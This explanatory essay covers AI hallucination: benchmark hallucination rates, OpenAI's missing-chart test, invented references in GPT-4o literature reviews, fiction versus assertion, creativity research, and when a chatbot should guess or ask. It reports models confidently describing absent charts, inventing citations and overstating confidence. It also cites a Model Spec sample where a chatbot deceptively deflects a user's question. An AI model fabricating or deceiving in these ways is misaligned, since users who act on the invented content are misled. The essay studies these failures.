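Some developers have cut guessing sharply. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro took first place with a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.1 had a rate of 81% and Grok 4 had 64%. Google's rate has since fallen to 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. In contrast, Anthropic's rate rose. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*,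 Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, though it scored seven points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8.

Part of the change since 2025 could come from the questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and rewrote others that were ambiguous or mistaken. Most models scored lower on the new set, so small differences between old and new results mean little. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% could be no worse than GPT-6 Astra's earlier 51%. But Fable 5.1's rate changed only from 73% to about 69%, so new questions are unlikely to explain a fall as large as Google's.

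Developers could also improve their models' scores by training on published questions. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' net scores on the public and private parts of the new set. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, so training on the public questions doesn't seem to have raised scores much.

Mistakes in the answer key are another problem, and they matter more as models improve. If 3% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that knows every fact will appear to get 3% of the questions wrong. Google DeepMind and Google Research built SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, partly to remove incorrect labels from an older OpenAI test. They also removed repeated questions and made the mix of topics more even.

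### Questions about a missing image

If someone asks a chatbot to summarise an attached budget but forgets to attach it, the chatbot should say that there is no attachment. A plausible summary would be entirely fabricated, and the user might not notice because they believe they sent the file.

To test for fabrication, OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a collection of questions about charts from scientific papers, and gave its models only the questions. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI published both figures when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, so neither describes a current model. The results also cover only one developer's models and one kind of image, and a model that detects a missing chart may not detect a missing spreadsheet.

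The 86.7% figure is how often o3 answered questions about missing charts, not how often it misread charts it was shown. Ordinary image tests cannot measure this fault because they always include the image. In FACTS Multimodal, for example, a wrong answer can come from misreading the picture or from lacking outside knowledge the question needs. In the missing-chart test, even an answer that happens to match the original chart is a fabrication.

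The question "Which line peaks first?" assumes there is a chart. Hornby's picture experiment found that people are worse at noticing mistakes in what a sentence assumes than in what it states, and o3's answers show a similar weakness. Training may add to this weakness. If nearly every chart question in a model's training comes with a chart, and training rewards a definite answer, it does little to teach the model to check whether the chart is there.

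### Invented references

References are easier to check than most claims because a publication either exists or does not. In a study published in *JMIR Mental Health*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, one general and one specialised for each of three conditions: major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. They then looked up every reference in academic databases.

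Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) did not exist. Another 64 were real publications with errors in the details, most often a wrong or invalid DOI, the code that identifies an article online. Invented references made up 6% of those on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have published far more about depression than about the other two, so this pattern fits the view that models fabricate more on subjects that appear less often in their training text.

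The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from six reviews from a single model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A current chatbot that searches for each article before citing it should invent fewer references, but it can still cite a real article for a claim that isn't in it. Checking whether a reference exists does not catch that error.

### Why the rates do not combine

The percentages in these tests measure different things, so they cannot be meaningfully averaged. Vectara reports the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, AA-Omniscience the share of missed questions that got a wrong answer, OpenAI the share of questions without a chart that got a confident answer, and Linardon and colleagues the share of references that do not exist.

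Even a single set of results can give several error rates, depending on what is counted. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the earlier AA-Omniscience questions. Its wrong answers made up about 24% of all questions, 25% of those it attempted and 73% of those it failed to get right. Similarly, GPT-4o's error rate for references is 20% if only invented references count, but 56% if errors in real ones count too.

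These tests don't give an overall fabrication rate for everyday use, because users ask chatbots a different mix of questions. AA-Omniscience, for example, leaves out questions that have become too easy, even though many users ask easy ones. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also notes that benchmarks tend to test a single task, such as summarising or answering questions. A lawyer who wants a contract summarised would learn more from a test on contracts than from an average across benchmarks.

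The seriousness of an error also matters, but most rates ignore it. Artificial Analysis accounts for it in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI for law firms. Judges check each piece of work against the documents supplied with the task, and work that contains a "material" hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A harmless addition can therefore pass, but someone has to decide what counts as material.

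### Short answers and evasive ones

Any test that counts only false statements favours models that say less. Suppose each claim in a model's summaries has a 98% chance of being supported by the source document, and errors are independent. About 10% of summaries with five claims will contain an error, compared with 33% of those with 20 claims. A developer could cut the reported error rate by about two-thirds just by making the summaries shorter, and could cut it further by having the model copy the first sentence of each article.

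The FACTS judges guard against this by rejecting inadequate answers before they check the claims. Other tests directly penalise omissions, which a count of false statements does not include. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of software questions, because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate does not fully solve the problem. Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and 22 incorrectly, and declines the other ten, roughly Fable 5.1's results. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 68.8%, and the two parts add 8.36 points to its index score. If it answers one of the ten declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71.0%,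 because there are fewer missed questions to divide by. The two parts then add 8.35 points, so the extra correct answer slightly lowers the index score. The net score, which is correct answers minus incorrect ones, rises from 46 to 47.

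## When invention is wanted, and whether curbing fabrication costs creativity

Tests for fabrication use tasks in which people want the truth. People also ask chatbots for bedtime stories, podcast names and clues for a murder-mystery party, and a chatbot that never invented anything would be useless for these requests. The murderer's motive in the party game has no support in any source, but it is not a fabrication, because nobody presents it as fact. The wording of a sentence often doesn't show whether the writer means it as fact, so readers have to rely on context.

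Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has defended hallucination as part of what makes chatbots creative. If he is right, a chatbot that fabricates less will write duller stories. Several experiments and two mathematical results are relevant to his claim, though most of the experiments use older models.

### Pretending to assert

"A wounded army doctor came home to London from Afghanistan" could come from a regimental history or a detective story. The philosopher John Searle, in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), asked what separates the two uses. A person who asserts something vouches for its truth, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and must believe it. Arthur Conan Doyle met none of these conditions when he wrote about Dr Watson, yet he was not lying. Searle concluded that novelists pretend to make assertions without intending to deceive, and that conventions shared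 with readers suspend the usual commitments. He also held that the author's intention makes a text fiction, not any feature of the text itself.

With a chatbot, the user's request usually has to take the place of the author's intention. Anthropic draws a related distinction in its constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, but not performative assertions, which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's own views. Claude can therefore brainstorm, play a role or write a persuasive essay without breaking these rules, even if the content is false.

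Requiring both speakers to know is stricter than Searle's test, because a private intention to write fiction is not enough. The stricter test suits chatbots, since users cannot inspect any intentions a chatbot may have. But it covers only the two parties to the conversation, and many texts are later read by other people. One text can also contain both performative and sincere assertions. Someone who asks for an essay in favour of school uniforms knows that Claude may not favour them, so the opinion is performative. But they will probably assume that any survey in the essay exists, so claims about a survey are not performative.

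### OpenAI's honesty rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. It consists mostly of instructions to the model, with sample replies labeled as compliant or as violations. Each instruction has a level of authority. Users can change many of the lower-level instructions, but nobody outside OpenAI can override those at the highest levels. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but acknowledges that they do not yet fully do so.

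An explicit instruction can override the default rule "Do not lie", but context alone cannot. The rule forbids withholding information that would materially change what the user believes, and it forbids intentionally untrue statements, even white lies. If a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the model may not reassure him that she will.

In one sample, a user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up official statistics. The approved reply has the Ministry of Finance announcing that unemployment fell to 2.3% and inflation dropped by 50%. OpenAI explains that this is not lying because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". A separate accuracy rule makes the same exception for creative writing, roleplay and reasoning about what might have happened.

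An untrue statement can also be permissible because a developer has authorised it. In another sample, a developer builds a chatbot called Fred on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and tells it to deflect if anyone asks about this. When a user does ask, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. The user wanted the truth and doesn't know about the instruction, so the reply is deceptive, not performative in Anthropic's sense. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies. The satirist's statistics need no such authorisation, because the satirist knows they are invented.

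OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

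Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, but the 2025 version already had a rule against flattery. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds them philosophically and practically similar. The revision seems to have changed the place of honesty in the document more than what honesty requires.

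One new rule that Mowshowitz quotes limits pretence: the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. A chatbot can write a story in which a clerk deletes a company's files, but it shouldn't delete files it has access to just because a user calls the company imaginary.

### Texts that are only partly invented

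Many requests call for both invention and fact, and users seldom say which parts must be true. Searle noticed that novels mix the two. He wrote that if Sherlock Holmes and Watson travel from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, even though Holmes and Watson never existed.

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a chapter about the Great Fire of London, seen by a baker's apprentice. The chatbot can invent the apprentice, his burnt hand and his quarrel with his master. But the fire should start in Pudding Lane in 1666, unless the novelist wants an alternative history. Samuel Pepys, who described the fire in his diary, is a harder case. Readers of historical novels accept invented dialogue for real people, but if a character reads aloud from the diary, many readers will think the words are genuine.

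The novelist might then ask for a historical note to print after the chapter. Readers expect such a note to be true, so the chatbot has to stop inventing mid-conversation. The chapter is still in its context, and it describes the invented apprentice in the same kind of sentence as Pepys. Unless the chatbot keeps track of where each detail came from, it could present the apprentice as a historical figure in the note.

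A CV allows much less invention. Suppose an applicant writes "Managed the shop's Instagram account, 2021–23" and asks a chatbot to make the CV more impressive. Like an apology added to a message about lateness, "Grew the shop's following by 40%" would suit the genre but have no basis in what the user wrote. The applicant asked for better wording, not new achievements. OpenAI's rule for tasks like this is that a model transforming a text should not change anything the user did not ask it to change.

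An applicant who says "make up some achievements" doesn't expect the truth, and neither does a satirist who asks for made-up statistics, but the employer reading the CV does. Judging a request only by what the requester expects would allow the false CV, so the expectations of whoever will rely on the text also have to count. The satirist's statistics are still acceptable if readers can tell that the article is a joke.

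Product descriptions mix claims that nobody checks with claims that buyers act on. A chatbot can call a mug "perfect for slow Sunday mornings" without evidence, but it needs evidence to call the mug dishwasher-safe because some buyers will rely on that when they wash it.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a user asks for a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day. One approved draft lists cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes, although the user had named no products. OpenAI labels the draft "40% off on baked goods this Mother's Day!" a violation because it repeats what the user provided, although that would be a virtue in a summary. The approved draft introduces its list as an option for showing off the shop's best pastries, so an attentive baker would replace the cronuts if the shop didn't sell them, but a baker in a hurry might advertise products the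 shop doesn't have.

Even a playful request can carry an unstated factual condition. Bown, in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, describes a supermarket app that invented recipes from the ingredients in a customer's basket. The app recommended serving one recipe, an "aromatic water mix", chilled, but the mixture would have produced chlorine gas. Customers wanted unusual combinations, but they also assumed that the drinks would be safe.

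Gaps in the record can tempt a biographer to invent, though readers take the whole biography as fact. Suppose a composer's letters from 1811 to 1813 are lost. If the biographer writes "She probably spent the winter in Vienna, where her publisher worked," readers can judge the guess because it is marked as uncertain and comes with a reason. But readers can't tell that the walk is invented in "She walked beside the frozen river, humming the slow movement." That sentence would be harmless in a novel about her. It may also be a likely continuation for a chatbot writing the biography, because the surrounding chapters are full of dated events and a paragraph about missing letters would break the pattern.

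### Inventions that lose their context

The satirist's statistic is precise and attributed to an official source, and nothing in the sentence is obviously a joke. Even a 50% drop in inflation could mean a fall from 4% to 2%. In the finished article, the headline and the surrounding jokes make it clear that the statistic is a joke too. If someone copies the sentence into a slide presentation, that context is lost, and the audience has as much reason to believe it as any other statistic on the slide.

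Another chatbot could spread the error by finding the slides in a search and repeating the unemployment figure. The reader would then get a false statistic, even though the first chatbot invented the figure legitimately and the second repeated it accurately and cited its source.

Pictures lose their context in the same way, as when a senator's staff displayed an AI-enhanced frame without realising that someone had edited it. Writers can reduce the risk by making the invention obviously false. Readers would probably still get the joke if someone copied, without its context, a report from the Ministry of Optimism that unemployment had fallen to minus 2%. This does not work for novels, where an obviously false detail would spoil the story.

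### Altman's defence and Bown's reply

Bown, who studies creative uses of computers at the University of New South Wales, reports Altman's argument that hallucinations are a good thing because GPT's strength lies in its creativity. Bown replies that people manage to be creative without getting their facts wrong or mistaking imagination for fact.

His reply draws on psychological research that describes creative work as a search. A creative problem has no known solution and no fixed procedure for finding one, so people generate candidates and then evaluate them. In brainstorming, participants produce as many ideas as they can and deliberately postpone judgement, because early criticism can close off a promising direction. The result depends both on inventing candidates and on someone rejecting the bad ones. Bown considered GPT a powerful generator and thought the user had to do the final evaluation.

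One of Bown's examples supports part of Altman's view. Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". GPT-4 continued it with "Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The subtitle is wrong and belongs to a different paper about evolution. If Bown had asked for possible titles for a new paper on the subject, the same words would have been a decent suggestion, although another author had already used the subtitle. The same process can produce both the false reference and the decent suggestion.

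The false references and the good suggestions come from the same process, but they need not increase or decrease together. A person or program that checks references can remove the false ones and leave the suggestions alone. Bown thought that language models had no such check, and preferred to say that everything GPT does is hallucination. That now looks too strong, because Nguyen and colleagues found signals inside open models that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, though the models often failed to act on them.

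### Three ways to reduce errors

Researchers tested whether reducing false statements always reduces creativity, as it would if invention and fabrication were inseparable. They applied three methods to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The methods had different effects on divergent creativity, which is producing novel and varied ideas rather than finding one solution that works.

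In the first method, chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, lists questions that would test the draft's claims, answers them separately, and then revises the draft. For example, if the draft lists five politicians as born in New York, the model checks each birthplace, finds that one was born in Boston, and removes that name. The model answers the questions without seeing the draft because it would otherwise tend to repeat the draft's mistakes. This method raised divergent creativity.

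DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", changes the odds of each token as the model writes. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional set of token probabilities at each one. DoLa compares an early layer with the final one:

score(token) = log p_final(token) − log p_early(token)

The method considers only tokens that the final layer already finds fairly likely, and favours those whose probability has grown most between the two layers. The idea is that early layers reflect what commonly follows the words, while later layers add more factual knowledge. Here is how the arithmetic might work for the capital of Australia, with invented probabilities:

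| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Final ÷ early | Chance after DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5% | 45% | 9.0 | 89% |
| Sydney | 35% | 40% | 1.1 | 11% |

DoLa raises the model's odds of writing "Canberra" rather than "Sydney" from slightly better than even to about eight to one. This corrects a probable error. In a story, many continuations may be equally good, and pushing the odds toward a few of them reduces variety without correcting anything. That could be why DoLa lowered divergent creativity, though the result alone does not establish the cause.

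The third method, retrieval-augmented generation, had little effect on divergent creativity. Retrieved documents could narrow the range of ideas by giving the model something to copy, or widen it by supplying unfamiliar material, and the two effects might cancel out.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. In NeoCoder, a model solves a programming problem, then has to solve it again without a technique it used, so it must find less obvious approaches. In CS4, a model writes stories that must satisfy many specific requirements at once, which makes it harder to reuse a plot from the training text. Neither task measures whether readers would enjoy the result, and inventiveness in programming may have little to do with inventiveness in fiction.

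The results count against the claim that reducing errors always reduces creativity. They also fit Bown's account fairly well. Chain-of-verification lets the model draft freely and evaluates the draft afterwards, as in brainstorming, while DoLa interferes with generation. The extra creativity might come more from the second draft than from the checking, since revising gives the model another chance to find something new. A comparison with a model that revised its draft without checking any facts would help separate the effects of revising and checking.

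None of the three methods retrains the model. Developers also reduce fabrication through training, which can change how a model writes in every setting. The experiments therefore do not show whether training a model to abstain from doubtful facts also makes its stories less inventive.

### Counting correct answers as creativity

He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, reach a conclusion closer to Altman's, that creativity always comes with hallucination. They tested four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions that had at least three accepted answers. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers scored the answers on two measures:

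hallucination = wrong answers / all answers

creativity = number of groups of correct answers with different meanings

Both scores rose when the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter model increased from 0.6 to 1.0. Larger models also tended to score higher on both.

The creativity score measures how many correct answers a model can give to a factual question, which is useful but has little to do with fiction. For example, one question is what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. "Nothing happens" and "They will pass through your system" are both correct and count as two creative answers. "You will be visited by the ghost of a dead watermelon farmer" counts as a hallucination, though most people would call it the most creative of the three.

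The scores also do not show that variety depends on error. Suppose that at a low temperature, 40 of the 50 answers are correct and fall into two groups, while at a higher temperature 30 are correct and fall into five. The creativity score rises from 2 to 5, and the hallucination score from 20% to 40%. Deleting the 20 wrong answers would reduce the hallucination score to zero but leave the creativity score at 5, because that score counts only groups of correct answers. A filter could therefore remove the errors and keep the added variety, though it is hard to build one that can identify the wrong answers.

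He and colleagues also looked inside the networks. They made the models answer from intermediate layers instead of waiting for the last one, and combined the two scores into a single figure for each layer i:

balance(i) = w_c · creativity(i) + w_h · (1 − hallucination(i))

Here creativity is rescaled from 0 to 1, and the weights w_c and w_h add up to 1. An intermediate layer often had a better balance than the last one, and in larger models the best layer tended to come early. Which layer is best depends partly on the weights, and a pharmacist would choose different weights from a poet. Earlier layers also give less confident predictions, so stopping early may produce variety for much the same reason that a higher temperature does.

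### Concepts that nobody can check yet

Current evidence may not show whether a new scientific idea is true or false, so comparing it with known facts cannot separate a promising proposal from nonsense. To study such ideas, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, had language models invent 32,400 new scientific concepts in three technical fields and collected 1,080 human judgements.

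The researchers mapped the concepts by novelty and verifiability, then divided the unverifiable area into "creative synthesis", which covers coherent new combinations, and "groundless fabrication", which covers the rest. Creative synthesis accounted for 4.7%. It still appeared when the researchers changed the model, the field, the way of generating concepts or the numerical representation used to compare meanings.

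At a share of 4.7%, a reader would go through about 21 such concepts, on average, to find one in the better region. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how easily the reader can recognise a good one. A chemist might dismiss 20 weak proposals in a few minutes, but testing them in a laboratory could take years. The finding supports Altman's case because some unsupported output is valuable, but it supports Bown's at least as much because most of that value depends on sorting the good concepts from the rest.

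Yan and colleagues also tested whether models could combine ideas to arrive at concepts that scientists introduced after the models' training data ended. In controlled settings, the models could approximate these concepts. This is better evidence of usefulness than a panel's opinion, because the scientists who introduced the concepts did not know about the test. But an experimenter who knows the later discovery can make the task easier by narrowing down which ideas to combine, which a working scientist cannot do in the same way. A model that produced a good concept among many also may not have been able to pick it out in advance.

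The term "groundless fabrication" is too strict. A weak proposal doesn't mislead anyone if the model labels it as a proposal, and Anthropic would count it as performative. It becomes a fabrication if the model presents it as an established theory or invents an experiment to support it. A chatbot can help with scientific ideas and remain honest as long as it keeps its proposals separate from the evidence.

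### Breadth against validity

Two mathematical results concern a simpler form of the conflict, between producing only valid text and being able to produce all of it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates that may itself be infinite. The strings in the chosen language are the valid ones. The opponent reveals them one at a time, and would eventually reveal every one. After each, the generator must produce a valid string that has not yet appeared. It may make mistakes at first, but must stop making them after some finite time.

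Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one method succeeds at this for any list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because for many such lists it is impossible to work out which language the opponent picked, so a generator can avoid mistakes without knowing the full rules.

For example, suppose the strings are whole numbers and the candidates are "all whole numbers", "0 and above", "−1 and above", "−2 and above" and so on. A generator that always names a positive number larger than any it has seen will never be wrong, whichever candidate the opponent picked. But it will never produce a negative number, even if every negative number is valid. It is like a storyteller who avoids mistakes by always telling the same kind of story. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse". Kleinberg and Mullainathan saw that their method could lose breadth this way and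 asked whether a generator could avoid it.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) defines a generator as having breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string that has not yet appeared, and nothing invalid. It proves that a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, cannot achieve breadth for most lists of candidate languages.

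The same example shows why. The opponent starts by revealing numbers from −1 upward. If the language is "−1 and above", a generator with breadth must eventually settle on exactly that range. The opponent waits for this and then reveals −2. The generator must then widen its range to "−2 and above", after which the opponent reveals −3. If the opponent continues forever, filling in the positive numbers along the way, every whole number eventually appears, so the language was "all whole numbers", but the generator kept settling on a narrower range. If it had allowed all the negative numbers from the start, it would have kept making mistakes whenever the language stopped at −1.

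The difficulty disappears if the generator also sees invalid strings. Learning that −3 is invalid rules out "all whole numbers" and every other candidate that contains −3, leaving only "0 and above", "−1 and above" and "−2 and above". Further examples show which of these is right. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with both valid and invalid examples, a generator can achieve breadth without lasting mistakes for any list of candidates that can be numbered. They suggest that feedback after pretraining can help because the model learns from it which outputs are bad.

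Deployed chatbots receive such feedback during training, so the negative result applies most directly to models trained only to imitate text. Search results and failed attempts to run code can also show a chatbot that an answer is wrong. All this feedback is still less than the complete supply of labelled examples that the positive theorem assumes, so neither result is guaranteed to hold for a real chatbot.

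The theorems also use an extreme standard: given endless examples, the generator must eventually make no mistakes and leave out nothing valid. They do not imply that cutting a model's error rate from 20% to 5% must remove any variety that a user would notice. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, they do not require the generator to produce strings in realistic proportions.

Breadth is also a poor measure of creativity. A generator could be able to produce every valid English sentence and still almost never write a good poem, while a novelist needs only one good plot at a time. The game also has a single fixed set of valid strings, whereas what is valid for a chatbot changes with each user request. "The dragon sleeps under the post office" is fine in a bedtime story but false in an answer about local wildlife. A chatbot that can tell these requests apart can be inventive when it writes the story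 and still be cautious when it answers the wildlife question.

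## When to fill a gap, flag it, ask or decline

On a Monday, a manager asks a chatbot to draft an invitation to a budget meeting "next Thursday". She could mean the Thursday of that week or the one after. Her request is underspecified because it leaves open something the chatbot must settle before writing the invitation. The chatbot could pick a date without comment, pick one and point out the assumption, ask her, check her calendar, or decline. Each is sometimes the right response, and comparing their expected harm and inconvenience helps to show when.

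### The cost of a guess and the cost of a question

Let p be the chance that the chatbot's best guess is right, and L the loss if it is wrong and nobody notices in time. Filling the gap silently then costs, on average,

(1 − p) · L

If the chatbot states its assumption, the user spends a little time r reading it, but can correct a mistake at a smaller cost l:

r + (1 − p) · l

A question costs q, the time the user takes to deal with it, however good the guess would have been.

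Suppose the chatbot is 90% likely to pick the right Thursday. A wrong date wastes 60 minutes if it goes out to the team, but takes 1 minute to fix if the manager spots it in the draft. Reading "I've assumed you mean the 18th" takes her 0.1 minutes, or six seconds. A question takes her 2 minutes, because she has to come back to the chat and then wait for the draft. On average, a silent guess takes up 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes and a stated one 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 minutes, so stating the assumption takes much less time than guessing silently or asking.

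The result changes when nobody can undo the mistake. Suppose a woman tells an agent (a chatbot that can take actions such as sending email or spending money) to pay Morgan the $400 she owes. Her contacts include two Morgans, the agent has a 95% chance of picking the right one, and the bank cannot reverse the payment. If the agent pays without asking, she loses 0.05 × $400 = $20 on average, and telling her afterwards recovers none of it. Asking first takes perhaps a dollar's worth of her time. The agent should therefore pay without asking only if its guess is more than 99.75% likely to be right.

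| Response | Expected cost | Meeting date | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | (1 − p)L | 6 minutes | $20 |
| Stated assumption | r + (1 − p)l | 0.2 minutes | $20 plus reading time, if stated afterwards |
| Question | q | 2 minutes | $1 |

A message sent before the payment, such as "I'll pay Morgan Lee at five o'clock unless you tell me otherwise," gives the woman a chance to correct the guess if she reads it before five.

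The comparison also assumes that people notice what the chatbot tells them. If the manager catches a wrong date only half the time, stating the assumption takes an average of 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 60) = 3.15 minutes, and asking a question is quicker. With these numbers, stating the assumption is quicker only if she catches at least about 70% of wrong dates.

Looking the answer up makes the agent's guess more likely to be right. If the agent finds that the woman has paid the same Morgan $400 every month for a year, its guess might be 99.9% likely to be right. The expected loss from guessing is then 40 cents, which is less than the cost of asking. If the agent declines, the user loses whatever the answer would have been worth. Declining makes most sense when the guess is poor and neither the user nor any available source can fill the gap.

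A chatbot also has to estimate p, and Wang and colleagues found that models report too much confidence. If a chatbot puts its chance of picking the right Thursday at 99% when it is really 90%, it will calculate that a silent guess wastes 0.6 minutes on average. It will then guess instead of asking, although the real average is 6 minutes.

### Rochester, the Giants, a card and a pill bottle

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes the same comparison in words, telling the model to weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. Before asking, the model should look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous, it should usually attempt an answer and say what further information would improve it.

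In one of the document's samples, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking whether they mean New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. But when a user asks who is on "the roster of the giants", OpenAI approves of asking whether they mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the football team in New York or the baseball team in Japan. It rejects a reply that simply lists the San Francisco players, unless the model's memory of earlier chats shows that the user supports that team.

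A small extension of the cost comparison explains the difference. Suppose that correcting a wrong guess takes the user as long as answering a question, q, plus the time w wasted on the wrong answer. If reading the stated assumption takes almost no time, guessing openly is cheaper than asking when

(1 − p)(q + w) < q, or w/q < p/(1 − p)

If 90% of people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York, the right-hand side is 9, so asking is better only if a list of the wrong colleges would waste more than nine times as much time as a question takes. If the best guess about the Giants has only a 50% chance of being correct, the right-hand side is 1, and guessing is better only if the wrong roster would waste less time than a question takes.

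Even so, the difference between the two samples is small. The rejected reply names the San Francisco Giants in its first line, so a football fan would lose only a few seconds. A reply that gave the baseball roster and offered to list the others would follow the Rochester pattern and probably satisfy most people.

When a user asks for help with a Valentine's card to her husband, OpenAI's Model Spec wants the model to ask about the tone and any memories she would like to mention. It rejects a complete card addressed to "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" because a generic card would not really advance the conversation. The chatbot has almost no chance of guessing the couple's memories, and a web search will not find them. The rejected card at least marks one gap with a placeholder, but a card that recalled a rainy weekend in Lisbon would present an invention as a memory. Still, a chatbot can write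 a card in seconds, so it could offer a short draft along with its questions. The Model Spec also recommends asking and starting work at the same time where feasible.

In the pill-bottle sample, a user sends a blurry photograph and asks what the pill is for. In the approved reply, the assistant says the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medication. "It looks like ibuprofen" is a violation. Ibuprofen is a reasonable guess, since many people keep it at home, but if the guess is wrong, someone could take the wrong drug. The user probably has the bottle at hand, so the question is easy to answer. "I can't answer that" is also a violation, because the assistant could have helped with one more message.

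Careful wording can sometimes avoid the need to fill a gap. If a user asks what questions to put to a nurse before a procedure, the model can write "your nurse" instead of "her", which assumes the nurse is a woman.

In another sample, a developer asks for Python code to be translated into JavaScript and wants only valid code in reply. The right translation depends on whether the code will run in a web browser or on a server. Asking which could break a program built to receive only code, so the approved reply assumes Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript on servers. It states this assumption in a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect how it runs.

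### How confident to sound

The Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This order alone isn't enough to decide how a model should respond, because the model has to choose its wording before it is clear whether the answer is right. The decision also depends on how much better or worse each outcome is.

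Suppose a confident answer scores 1 point if right and −5 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 0.9 if right and −1 if wrong, and no answer scores 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, hedging beats not answering when 0.9p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 53%. Answering confidently beats hedging when 0.1p > 4(1 − p), or when p is above about 98%. The model should therefore say that it doesn't know below 53%, hedge between the two thresholds, and answer plainly above 98%. Hedging adds a middle option to Kalai and colleagues' choice between answering and abstaining. If a confident error lost only 1.5 points, as it might in a pub quiz, the upper threshold would fall to about 83%.

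OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. A warning that can't affect any decision only takes time to read. By default, the model should use phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages, and give uncertain quantities as round numbers or ranges. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100–150" are acceptable, but "127" is a violation because it is more precise than the evidence supports.

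The samples do not always follow the ranking, which places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one. In one sample, about a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI gives the same label, "minor issues", to a reply that admits defeat after several attempts and to one that gives a wrong answer but admits to a doubtful assumption. It treats the reply "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, so giving up is more acceptable after a real attempt.

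### What the October 2026 revision keeps and adds

The October 2026 version of the Model Spec keeps the basic approach to ambiguity. Comparing it with the earlier version, Mowshowitz finds that the model should still follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request where it can and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check with the user when they might regret a request, such as one to send an angry email.

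The new text also limits how much the model may guess. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants it to understand what people actually want and not follow their instructions word for word. But Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. According to Newsroom America, for example, the model may take a particular side in an argument when asked to, but should not assume that a user wants this just because they might like to hear it.

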